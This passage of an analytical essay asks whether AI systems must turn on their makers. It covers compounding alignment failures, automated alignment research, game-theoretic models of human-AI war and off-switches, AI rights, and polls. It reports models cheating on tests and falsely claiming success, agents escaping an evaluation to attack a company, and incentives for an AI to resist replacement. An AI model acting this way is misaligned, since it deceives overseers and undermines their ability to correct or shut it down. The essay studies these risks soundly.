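| Each generation starts with a 1% risk, and … | Lineages with the makers' aims after 100 generations |
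|---|---|
| there are no checks | 37% |
| checks catch nine failures in ten | 90% |
| checks catch nine in ten of one half of the failures, and none of the other half | 58% |
| there are no checks, but the risk falls by a tenth with each generation | 90% |
| there are no checks, and the risk grows by a fiftieth with each generation | 4% |
| there are no checks, but makers correct half of all stray lineages in each round | 98% |

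The last row shows that the two premises are closely connected. The 37 per cent figure is based on the assumption that nobody can correct a stray machine. If makers can still correct half of the stray lineages in each round, small divergences never accumulate, even over thousands of generations. Losing the ability to correct machines would therefore be much worse than an occasional failure of alignment.

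The odds also depend on whether failures are independent. If every generation relies on the same alignment method, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the method doesn't work at all, then there is a 99 per cent chance that all 100 generations succeed. This is much better than the 37 per cent for independent failures, but a failure would affect every lineage that used the method, and there might be no sound machines left to help repair the others.

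The number of generations depends on the pace of development. If developers waited the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes before using each model in research on the next, 100 generations would take at least 16 to 25 years. After ten generations with no checks, about 90 per cent of lineages would still have their makers' aims.

### Letting AI align AI

Human researchers may be too slow to check every generation, so many people in AI companies hope to hand part of the work to AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report one of the most encouraging tests of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

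In one experiment, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked to reduce ten common failures in smaller models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the smaller model for about half an hour and checked its scores on several public tests before trying again. The best-scoring method for each failure also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further trials kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

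Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers experienced in AI safety for ideas, allowing up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after about six hours on average. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150.

In the experiment most relevant to a chain of generations, a weaker model aligned a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on a set of alignment tests. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already had some training related to alignment, the tests covered only the ten failures, and nobody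 checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this kind of success may not extend to the problems that matter most. They assume only that some research tasks lack clear criteria for success and that human judgement of the results is systematically flawed, not that the AIs doing the research are secretly working against people. One such task is deciding how well a model's honesty in tests predicts its honesty when it has real power.

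On tasks like this, training an AI on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes no human researcher would think to look for. For example, an agent might write a test for secret scheming and put the word "scheming" in the file name, where the model under test can read it. AI can also produce far more research than people can check carefully, and its arguments may eventually become too hard for anyone to follow.

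Bowkis and colleagues are especially worried about combining evidence. Suppose a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten studies each double the odds that it is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, leaving a risk of about 0.1 per cent. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may count as no more than one study, which would leave the odds at 2 to 1 and the risk at 33 per cent. Studies by copies of one AI are likely to share assumptions, and so are the checks in the generations calculation.

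Science usually recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. They could safely be wrong for decades because the experiments were harmless. In AI alignment, people might discover a shared mistake only after releasing a dangerous machine, which would by then also be helping to assess its successor.

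The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument, and chose failures that public tests can measure partly because of it. They also warn that there are no tests yet for new or rare failures, and that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their results support using AI to repair known faults, but are much weaker support for letting AI decide whether its successor is safe.

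Conitzer is doubtful about handing all alignment research over to machines. Building the final automated alignment researcher would be the last alignment work people did, so they would have to get it right without knowing what the machines would face. He thinks such a system would be better than nothing if people are going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

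### Humans who serve ants

Even a machine that wanted to obey and accepted every correction could pose a problem, because its makers might not know what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer illustrates this with seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants, though he doesn't explain how the ants got them to serve.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, exactly as ants would wish. When a disease kills the colony, they don't know what to do because no ant ever told them to study medicine. In the second, they are free to act as they like and get satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colony. They farm anteaters to have more to kill, and the ants can't object because they can't understand what a farm is.

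Later memoirs describe more careful arrangements. Humans can't explain infection to an ant when they may only give information. If they may do only what an ant could recognise, they can lead infected ants away but can't make a medicine. In the sixth memoir, they must preserve the ant hill but can change everything else, so they fill Mars with laboratories that protect ants. In the seventh, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides to send some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light, though it is unclear whether the question has an answer.

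Many alignment methods resemble one of these arrangements, and Conitzer concludes that they may not work for an AI as far above us as we are above ants. He doesn't consider the problem hopeless and accepts that many researchers may have a more modest machine in mind. People might also understand much more than ants can, given enough time and help. We can at least make general requests that no ant could express, such as asking an AI not to take irreversible steps without our consent, although it might be hard to say what counts as consent if the AI's plan is sufficiently alien.

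The memoirs also give less support to the Catalyst than one might expect. The anteater farms do harm the ants, but in several other memoirs the ants suffer because their servants are too restricted to help, which is a serious waste of the servants' abilities but not a conflict.

### Hostility or zeal?

Today's machines are much closer to us than we are to ants, and their behaviour offers some evidence on both premises. By 2025, researchers had run tests in which AI models deceived people, hid their abilities or resisted shutdown. Carlsmith reads most of these cases as attempts to finish the task or to serve a recognisable goal, such as being helpful. He allows that in a few cases the model might have valued power or survival for its own sake, but he had seen no especially worrying case of a model pursuing a truly alien goal.

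Models sometimes cheat or falsely claim success, according to developers' own figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers cheated in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

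The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

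The behaviour in these reports doesn't look much like hostility, since a hostile machine would harm people even when this did nothing for its task, and the reports describe no such case. But it doesn't quite look like zeal for the assigned task either. Someone who assigns an impossible coding task wants to be told that it is impossible, and a model that cheats gives them a passing test and no working program. Some of these models seem to prioritise the score over the work, which is already a small divergence from their makers' aims. Zeal wouldn't be very reassuring anyway, since the Catalyst also thought it was only carrying out its instructions.

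The evidence on whether makers can correct their machines is mixed. OpenAI contained its agents and kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, so it was still able to correct them. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI's technical report says the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Being able to shut agents down is of little use while nobody knows that they need to be shut down.

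Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions appear in their written reasoning or the models do something obviously deceptive. A later model might do neither, and investigators might then have no way to tell whether it had attacked a company out of zeal, out of hostility or by mistake.

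## If machines and makers want different things, is war inevitable?

If machines want different things from their makers, and their makers can no longer correct them, the two are in much the same position as rival countries. Countries have conflicts of interest all the time but rarely fight over them. The argument's eleventh premise, that no lasting settlement is possible, needs a reason why makers and machines would be worse than countries at avoiding war.

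### Why war is a puzzle

War harms both sides, so both would gain by agreeing to a settlement that reflects its likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks what stops them. In his example, two players can share $100 if they agree on a split. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

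A slightly different version is easier to apply to machines. Let *p* be side A's chance of winning and *d* the share of the prize that war destroys. War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to its opponent, so both sides do better with any division that gives A a share between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

These divisions make up the *bargaining range*. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, it runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If *p*, A's chance of winning, rises to 0.95, it runs from 0.76 to 0.96. Both ranges are 0.2 wide because the width always equals *d*, the share that war destroys.

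This is a problem for the Catalyst's claim that conflict follows when machines surpass their makers. In the model, superiority changes who gets what, but it doesn't remove the deals that both sides prefer to war. Makers with a 5 per cent chance of winning might have to accept as little as 4 per cent of the prize, a terrible deal that would still avoid war.

The result depends on the assumption that neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake or likes gambling with its survival, so a machine that wanted above all to destroy its makers would fall outside the model. The sides must also be able to divide whatever they disagree about. Fearon thinks truly indivisible issues are rare. His example of a prize that seems indivisible is the Spanish throne, which France and Prussia went to war over in 1870, but he points out that the two candidates could in principle have taken turns. He also notes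 that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out building contracts.

Different aims alone don't explain a war. Fearon argues that an explanation has to show why two sides can't find a deal or can't trust each other to keep it.

### Misjudging the other side

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (AI and Society, 2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that deals between humans and AI would be unusually fragile. The two sides might misjudge each other's strength, the balance of power might shift, and they might lack the shared boundaries that help human enemies limit a war.

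If both sides overestimate their chances, the bargaining range can disappear. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize. Makers who expect to win with 70 per cent probability will demand at least 0.56 of the original prize, and machines that expect to win with 60 per cent probability will demand at least 0.48. These demands add up to 1.04, which exceeds the whole prize. With this much destruction, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 125 per cent.

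Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. A test score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Weapons that kill people may have no effect on software. Nobody can read a machine's plans from its inner workings, and it may act differently in a war than it did in tests. He concedes that the two sides might still agree about the odds if both find the outcome equally hard to predict. But they may analyse the evidence differently, and people who can't imagine a machine as an opponent may be certain of victory. In the example, makers who are certain of winning will reach no deal with machines that put their own chance of winning above 25 per cent.

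According to Fearon, the two sides don't simply compare what they know because each has a reason to bluff, and because revealing a military plan can ruin it. If a machine proved its strength by explaining how it would escape from its makers' computers, its makers would soon block that route.

Goldstein's remedy is better measurement, including tests of abilities that matter in a war, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games. Unlike generals, makers can run copies of their opponent in simulations, although a machine may deliberately perform badly. But better measurement would also show makers more clearly how quickly they were losing ground, and a declining side can have good reason to fight even when nobody has misjudged anything.

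### Where would a war stop?

Human enemies often hold back even while fighting. They may spare cities, stay on their own side of a river or leave their nuclear weapons unused. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with *focal points*, solutions that stand out to both sides without any discussion. When several people each write down a positive whole number and win a prize only if all the numbers match, they tend to choose 1.

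Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a Stag Hunt, like one version of the game between rival developers. In his example, a limited war gives each side a payoff of 0.4 and a total war gives each 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is then the better choice for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, and a focal point can give it that confidence.

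Many human focal points depend on symmetry. Each country spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. Machines might have no cities, civilians or territory, and their data centres might stand in human towns. Goldstein therefore suggests giving AI a territory, such as Antarctica, or reviving the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a "price list" for acts of war. Such a list might match each human city with a particular group of computers.

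But it isn't clear that machines would lack focal points. A language model trained on human writing has learned common focal points such as rivers, Geneva and the number 1. Fearon also finds it far-fetched that a few players who could talk to each other would fail to solve a Stag Hunt. Even if focal points are missing, their absence mainly makes a war worse once it has started. If both sides expected a war to destroy 60 per cent of the prize instead of 20 per cent, their bargaining range would be three times as wide. The lack of focal points therefore supports the Catalyst's claim of "destruction" more than its claim that this is "inevitable".

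### The power shift

War can break out even between two sides that judge each other's strength correctly and could easily agree on boundaries. The historian Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. Political scientists call such a change in each side's chance of winning a *power shift*. If the declining side starts a war before its rival grows stronger, they call it a *preventive war*.

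This could happen between makers and machines. Suppose they must divide something worth 1 in each of 11 rounds, which could be years. A war in the first round would give the winner all 11 rounds but destroy a fifth of their value. The makers would win with 70 per cent probability, so they expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 11 = 6.16 from fighting.

If the makers keep the peace, their chance of winning a war falls to 20 per cent from the second round on. War would then be worth only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 a round to them, so the machines have no reason to offer them more. Even if the machines give them everything in the first round to prevent war, the makers get at most 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6, much less than they can expect from attacking at once.

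Both sides would do better with a deal than with war. If the makers received 60 per cent of every round, they would get 6.6 instead of the 6.16 they can expect from war, and the machines would get 4.4 instead of 2.64. The machines could sincerely promise this division in the first round. But in the second they could demand nearly everything, and the makers would have to accept. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later.

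The result holds even if the makers always get the best terms in the bargaining range. They would then receive 0.36 in each later round, or 4.6 in all, which is still less than 6.16.

Fearon emphasises that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not necessarily an attack. Before the First World War, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

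This is the most convincing form of the self-improvement argument because it explains why machines surpassing their makers would lead to fighting. It requires only different aims, a large change in power and nobody to enforce a deal, not malice or a mistake. Goldstein expects the change in power to come from more data and computing power, abilities that appear suddenly, and recursive self-improvement.

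However, this war differs from the one in the Catalyst's slogan because the makers start it, as the quarians did, while they are still the stronger side. If they wait until the machines have surpassed them, they lose most of their reason to attack. Because they act on an expectation, they may also attack machines that would never have surpassed them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to states, one of which might attack another that seemed about to build superintelligence.

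### What makes a shift dangerous

How much is lost in a war makes a large difference. The table shows the lowest chance of winning after the first round at which the makers still prefer peace. It assumes that the machines give the makers everything in the first round and afterwards offer them only what they would expect to get by fighting.

| Share that war destroys | What the makers expect from war now | Lowest later chance that allows peace |
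|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.16 | 64.5% |
| 50% | 3.85 | 57% |
| 80% | 1.54 | 27% |
| 90% | 0.77 | Any |

If war would destroy 90 per cent of everything, the makers prefer peace no matter how weak they become. The danger arises when war would destroy little. While machines are still easy to switch off, stopping them does hardly any damage, so there is little to gain from a deal with them.

The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose the makers' chance of winning again falls from 70 to 20 per cent, but in ten steps of 5 points. In the first round the machines can offer 0.96. If the makers accept, they can still fight in the second round with a 65 per cent chance of winning, which is worth 0.65 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.2. The total is 6.16, the same as they could get by fighting at once. The machines then have to offer 0.88 in the second round, 0.80 in the third, and so on down to 0.16 in the last. The makers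 end up just as weak as before, but they would never do better by fighting.

In this model, power can change hands peacefully if it shifts slowly enough. This agrees with Fearon's later work on continuous shifts, which Goldstein cites. Goldstein's historical examples of dangerous shifts are sudden, such as Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and Iraq's nuclear programme. How fast machines improve themselves may therefore matter more for peace than how capable they finally become.

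Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capability and ruling out recursive self-improvement. In the example, a cap that left the makers with a 65 per cent chance of winning would give them up to 1 + 10 × 0.65 × 0.8 = 6.2 from peace, slightly more than the 6.16 from war. At 64 per cent they would fight, and nobody can measure the odds of an unprecedented war to within a percentage point. A speed limit of 5 points a round would let the machines grow much stronger in the end, but it would need equally precise measurement.

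### Is a right to self-improvement negotiable?

Goldstein thinks the two sides might well fight over the cap itself, because machines would want to improve themselves and people would want to stop them. "No obvious compromise is possible", he writes, because allowing limited self-improvement also allows a limited power shift. He compares the problem to the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground gains a military advantage that makes any later deal less secure.

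But a limited power shift doesn't always lead to war, as the example with ten small steps shows. In *Bargaining over power*, the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising side wouldn't give up some of its future strength to reassure its opponent. The opponent doesn't have to trust it not to use weapons it has given up. In Chadefaux's basic model, both sides have full information and can bargain over the sources of their power as well as over the prize. He proves that they then never go to war, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been.

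In the 11-round example, the machines themselves have a reason to propose the cap. They receive about 4.8 under it, even after giving up the whole first round, compared with 2.64 from war.

Chadefaux finds many historical cases of this kind of bargaining. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. After the Second World War, France and Germany placed their coal and steel, which they would have needed for another war, under a common authority. Chadefaux suspects that most successes leave no trace, because a country that expects trouble may never start building a fleet. But he acknowledges that arms control in the 1930s failed to prevent Germany's rise.

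He also sets out conditions under which bargaining over power can fail, and AI meets several of them uncomfortably well.

- *Some power is hard to give up.* A country can sink a battleship, but it can't easily hand over experience or knowledge. Chadefaux replies that knowledge usually needs material things to be of any military use. For AI, this would be computing power, which governments can count. But if algorithms keep improving at the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a fixed limit on chips would let effective compute grow 243-fold in five years. The limit would have to shrink by two-thirds every year to keep capability constant.
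- *Power can come in large jumps.* The first nuclear weapon changes a country's position much more than the next hundred tanks do. If the smallest useful improvement to a machine brought a jump of this size, it would be impossible to grant a small one.
- *The prize can itself be a source of power.* China might not agree to grow more slowly just to reassure its neighbours, because it wants the wealth as well as the strength. Machines that could cure diseases would be valuable to their makers for the same abilities that made them formidable.
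- *The rising side may be impatient.* In the example with ten steps, the machines make large concessions early because they expect to gain later. A machine that expected its makers to replace it within a year would have little reason to do so.
- *Other rivals may be watching.* A company or country that limits its machines to keep the peace with them also weakens itself against competitors that don't.
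- *Leaders change.* A new government may abandon its predecessor's agreement, and an improved machine may not feel bound by a promise that an earlier version made.

Goldstein's claim is therefore right if self-improvement comes in jumps, or if people can't check whether machines are keeping to a limit. It doesn't follow just because self-improvement increases power.

A machine might even welcome a ban on building more capable AI. If Salib is right that machines would fear creating successors with other goals, the ban would protect them as well as their makers. The two sides would then only have to agree on how to enforce it.

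Goldstein sees the same difficulty in bargaining over an off switch, because accepting one makes a machine less powerful. By Chadefaux's reasoning, that loss of power would make accepting the switch a credible concession. But a machine that gave its makers complete power to switch it off would have to trust them not to abuse that power, so the makers would now have the commitment problem. A switch that worked only under certain conditions, or only if several parties agreed, might suit both sides better, if anyone could build one that a capable machine couldn't get around.

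### Giving machines something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to change what both sides gain from peace. Under today's laws, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If only 40 per cent of its goals overlap with the company's, the company has a strong reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI therefore has reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts the two sides in a Prisoner's Dilemma over whether to disable each other.

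Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects the worst. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more capable, and the right would benefit the AI only at humans' expense.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI might find a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Courts could enforce millions of small bargains like this, though not a grand treaty in which humans and AI promised not to destroy each other, since the victim of a breach would not be around to sue. Each bargain would leave both parties slightly better off, and a war would end all of these bargains. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so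 fines would begin to deter it.

In the 11-round example, trade would have to be worth about a third of a point per round to the makers to avert the preventive war, because 2.6 + 11 × 0.324 is about 6.16. That may be a modest amount if AI can really cure cancers. But the makers would also have to keep those gains after the machines became stronger, and machines that could dictate how to divide the prize could also set the price of a cure. Competition among many machines for human customers might keep prices down, but machines that acted together could take most of the gains.

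People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on *comparative advantage*, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can produce 100 designs or make 20 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one design or make two repairs. To make one repair, the machine gives up five designs, while the person gives up only half a design. If the machine trades two designs for each of the person's repairs, both gain.

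This shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than theft. If the land and electricity that support one person could run another machine, the machines might gain more by taking them. The principle also doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein claim only that trade may stay worthwhile for much longer than many people expect.

Another objection is that property is a source of power. An AI that can save its earnings can buy more chips, which would speed up the shift that makes its makers want to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that the incentives for peace outweigh this danger, and that the law could punish AI for making itself too powerful. Such a law would still need courts and police stronger than the AI. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *44* (2025), Salib also discusses whether companies could profitably make AI systems with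 rights. A company that had to let its AI keep part of the AI's earnings would have less reason to build it.

The proposal also depends on timing. People can ignore a weak AI's claims with little risk, while an AI strong enough to insist on them may no longer need a court. The proposal is most useful between those stages, if lawmakers act before they are forced to.

### When one side is far stronger

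Goldstein limits his analysis to machines with roughly human-level power. People don't negotiate with the ants whose hills they step on, because ants can't hurt them enough to make negotiating worthwhile.

The bargaining model still technically holds in this case, but it stops being useful. If the machines would win 99.9 per cent of the time and war would destroy only a thousandth of the prize, both sides would still prefer some deals to fighting. Those deals would give the makers between about 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the prize. War might be avoided, but only because the makers had almost nothing left to bargain with.

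The result would then depend much more on what the machines wanted than on anything the makers could threaten or offer. If the machines needed the makers' land or electricity, they could take it, dominating or destroying the makers without much of a fight. The Catalyst's comparison of the Reapers to a fire fits this case. If the machines needed nothing that people had, they might ignore people, as Golem did. Machines that cared about people might look after them.

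War in the ordinary sense is a danger mainly during the limited period when each side can seriously hurt the other. The faster machines become more capable, the shorter this period is, but power also shifts more abruptly and the two sides have fewer chances to adjust their bargains.

### What "inevitable" would require

A power shift doesn't have to end in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this account, chance determines which of the disputes that meet them lead to war.

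The best case for the Catalyst's word "inevitable" is probably that even a small risk of war, repeated often enough, will eventually lead to one. As with the peace between the quarians and the geth, the outcome depends on whether the risk fades. If each new generation of machines causes a crisis with an independent 5 per cent risk of war, the chance of at least one war in 100 crises is 99.4 per cent. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with each crisis, the chance stays below 10 per cent however many crises follow.

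The power shift gives some support to the first calculation, because each improvement can upset the bargain reached after the previous one. The second would be more realistic if the machines' growth levelled off, both sides got better at measuring and limiting it, or trade made peace more valuable over time. Nobody has the data to choose between them, because no crisis of this kind has happened.

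Between these two cases, war can be inevitable in the long run yet far from certain even after a great many crises. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent in the first crisis, half of that in the second, a third of the first in the third, and so on. The risks fall slowly enough that the chance of war approaches 100 per cent if the crises never end. But that chance is only about 23 per cent after 100 crises and about 51 per cent after a million.

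## How common is the fear, and does retelling the story have effects?

Pollsters can measure how many people worry about a war between machines and their makers, although nobody can yet measure the risk of one. The worry could affect that risk if it changes how people build and treat machines, or if machines learn behaviour from stories about rebellion.

### An old fear

Isaac Asimov called the fear that created beings will turn on their creators the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. He had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, and thought these stories ignored how engineers work. Knives have handles and staircases have banisters, so he expected robots to have safeguards too. This reply is sensible if makers know how to build the safeguards, but how to do so is much less clear for AI than it was for staircases.

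Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal looked at about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for a study in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2019. They found four hopes about intelligent machines, each paired with a fear:

- living much longer, and losing one's humanity in the process;
- freedom from work, and becoming unnecessary;
- machines that satisfy every desire, and people who no longer need each other;
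- power over one's enemies, and an uprising by the machines that provide it.

Cave and Dihal argue that whether a hope turns into its matching fear depends on control. They pair the hope for power with the fear of an uprising, and the hope for an easier life with the fear of becoming unnecessary. The Catalyst's makers only want easier lives, yet the speech about limits ends with the fear of an uprising.

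Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan also asked 1,078 people in Britain about these eight visions. Only two, easier lives and longer lives, aroused more excitement than concern.

### What recent surveys find

Four American surveys from 2026 cover fears of AI in general and of losing control of it. They are Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

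| Survey | Who and when | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June | 52% are more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life; 71% expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years |
| CBS News and YouGov | 2,051 US adults, 16–18 September | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people; even more worry that people will use them to harm others |
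| Quinnipiac University | US adults, published 30 September | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | US adults, published 8 October | 64% say AI is developing too fast; 8 in 10 want it kept under human control |

The 73 per cent may include people who think the danger is unlikely. The question was whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and someone who gives this a 2 per cent chance might well be somewhat concerned. Only 38 per cent said they were very concerned. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own.

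Most Americans therefore seem to take the Catalyst's kind of danger seriously, but worry more about people using AI to do harm. How the danger ranks against nearer worries is harder to judge, partly because harm by people using AI could mean anything from telephone fraud to a biological weapon. The figures of 71 and 73 per cent don't measure the same thing either, since expecting fewer jobs is a forecast and being concerned about survival is a feeling. The worries also go together, since CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other respects.

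News reports about these fears tend to be more alarming than the survey answers they describe. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll as showing that most Americans accept AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, but people can accept that something could happen without being terrified of it. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey in which fear of AI outranked the fear of loved ones dying. However, a fear of "AI" may be a fear of unemployment, and a ranking doesn't show how many people think about either danger on an ordinary day.

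Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of respondents expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, surprisingly close to the figure in March, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026, but among those aged 30 and over most of the rise came in the first two years.

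Americans are also unusually worried. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea and a median of 34 per cent. Films about murderous robots are popular in many countries, so they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Few people seem to think that disaster is inevitable. CBS News found that very few want to stop AI completely, because most also want the United States to stay ahead of China and hope for medical discoveries. In a Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent chose to pause AI until developers' most powerful systems can undergo a safety evaluation, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down.

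### Warnings in Washington

People who warn publicly about AI usually assert only some of the argument's premises. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, briefed members of Congress on 16 September 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, he told reporters that AI is now "designing better AI" and will "get out of control unless we do something". He thought lawmakers had about a year to act.

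Hinton asserts that recursive self-improvement has begun, that superintelligence may be only a few years away, and that people will then be unable to correct it. Unlike the Catalyst, he doesn't consider the outcome inevitable, because he thinks makers can still slow down.

Senator John Kennedy, the only Republican who attended, said that even a 1 per cent chance of AI becoming an independent species superior to humans would be enough to take the danger seriously, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"*. This view needs much weaker premises, which only have to be possible, but it doesn't settle how much a given precaution is worth.

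Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He predicted "superhuman systems" that would "acquire real power and resources", which is what one would expect from instrumental convergence. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he sees no risk of extinction from current models but fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

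Coxon also gives a reason for the missing seventh premise, that makers will grant permission. He told Axios that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, although Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He doesn't think the outcome is fixed either, because he considers a temporary ban on improving models possible.

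Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He wrote that the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, which bears on the ninth premise, about diverging aims. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That is a remarkable estimate from someone who works in the industry, but it is far from a claim that created intelligences will always fight their makers.

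### The sceptics' reasons

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and now runs AMI Labs, has no concerns about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he called an AI takeover science fiction at a press event in Seoul and gave three reasons. He said that current AI isn't intelligent enough to control humanity, and that no vastly superior machine will suddenly appear because progress is gradual and spread across many fields. He also said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

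Coxon agrees with the first of these reasons. His point about gradual progress, like Thorstad's objections, counts against a sudden leap but not against the fourth premise. The comparison with jets assumes that AI developers can learn from failures as aircraft engineers did, but they can do so only if people survive the failures and can tell what went wrong.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blames the recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test AI. Better sandboxes would certainly help, but the leak that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet doesn't explain why hundreds of them attacked a company once they got there.

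In the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He doesn't find the idea absurd and is happy for people to discuss it as science fiction. He objects mainly to its being the dominant topic, which he thinks does great harm. He attributes much of the alarm inside AI companies to naive 25-year-olds, many of them from philosophy or the humanities. This can explain only part of the alarm, since Coxon is a 27-year-old mathematician and Hinton is 78.

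### Does it matter that the idea comes from fiction?

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, also brought up science fiction in September. NTV's *"Yapay zekanın babası" uyardı. "Bir şeyler yapmazsak kontrolden çıkacak"* (2026) quotes him in translation as calling recent events an incredibly crazy science-fiction scenario. He meant this as a reason to act, whereas LeCun uses the same comparison as a reason not to worry.

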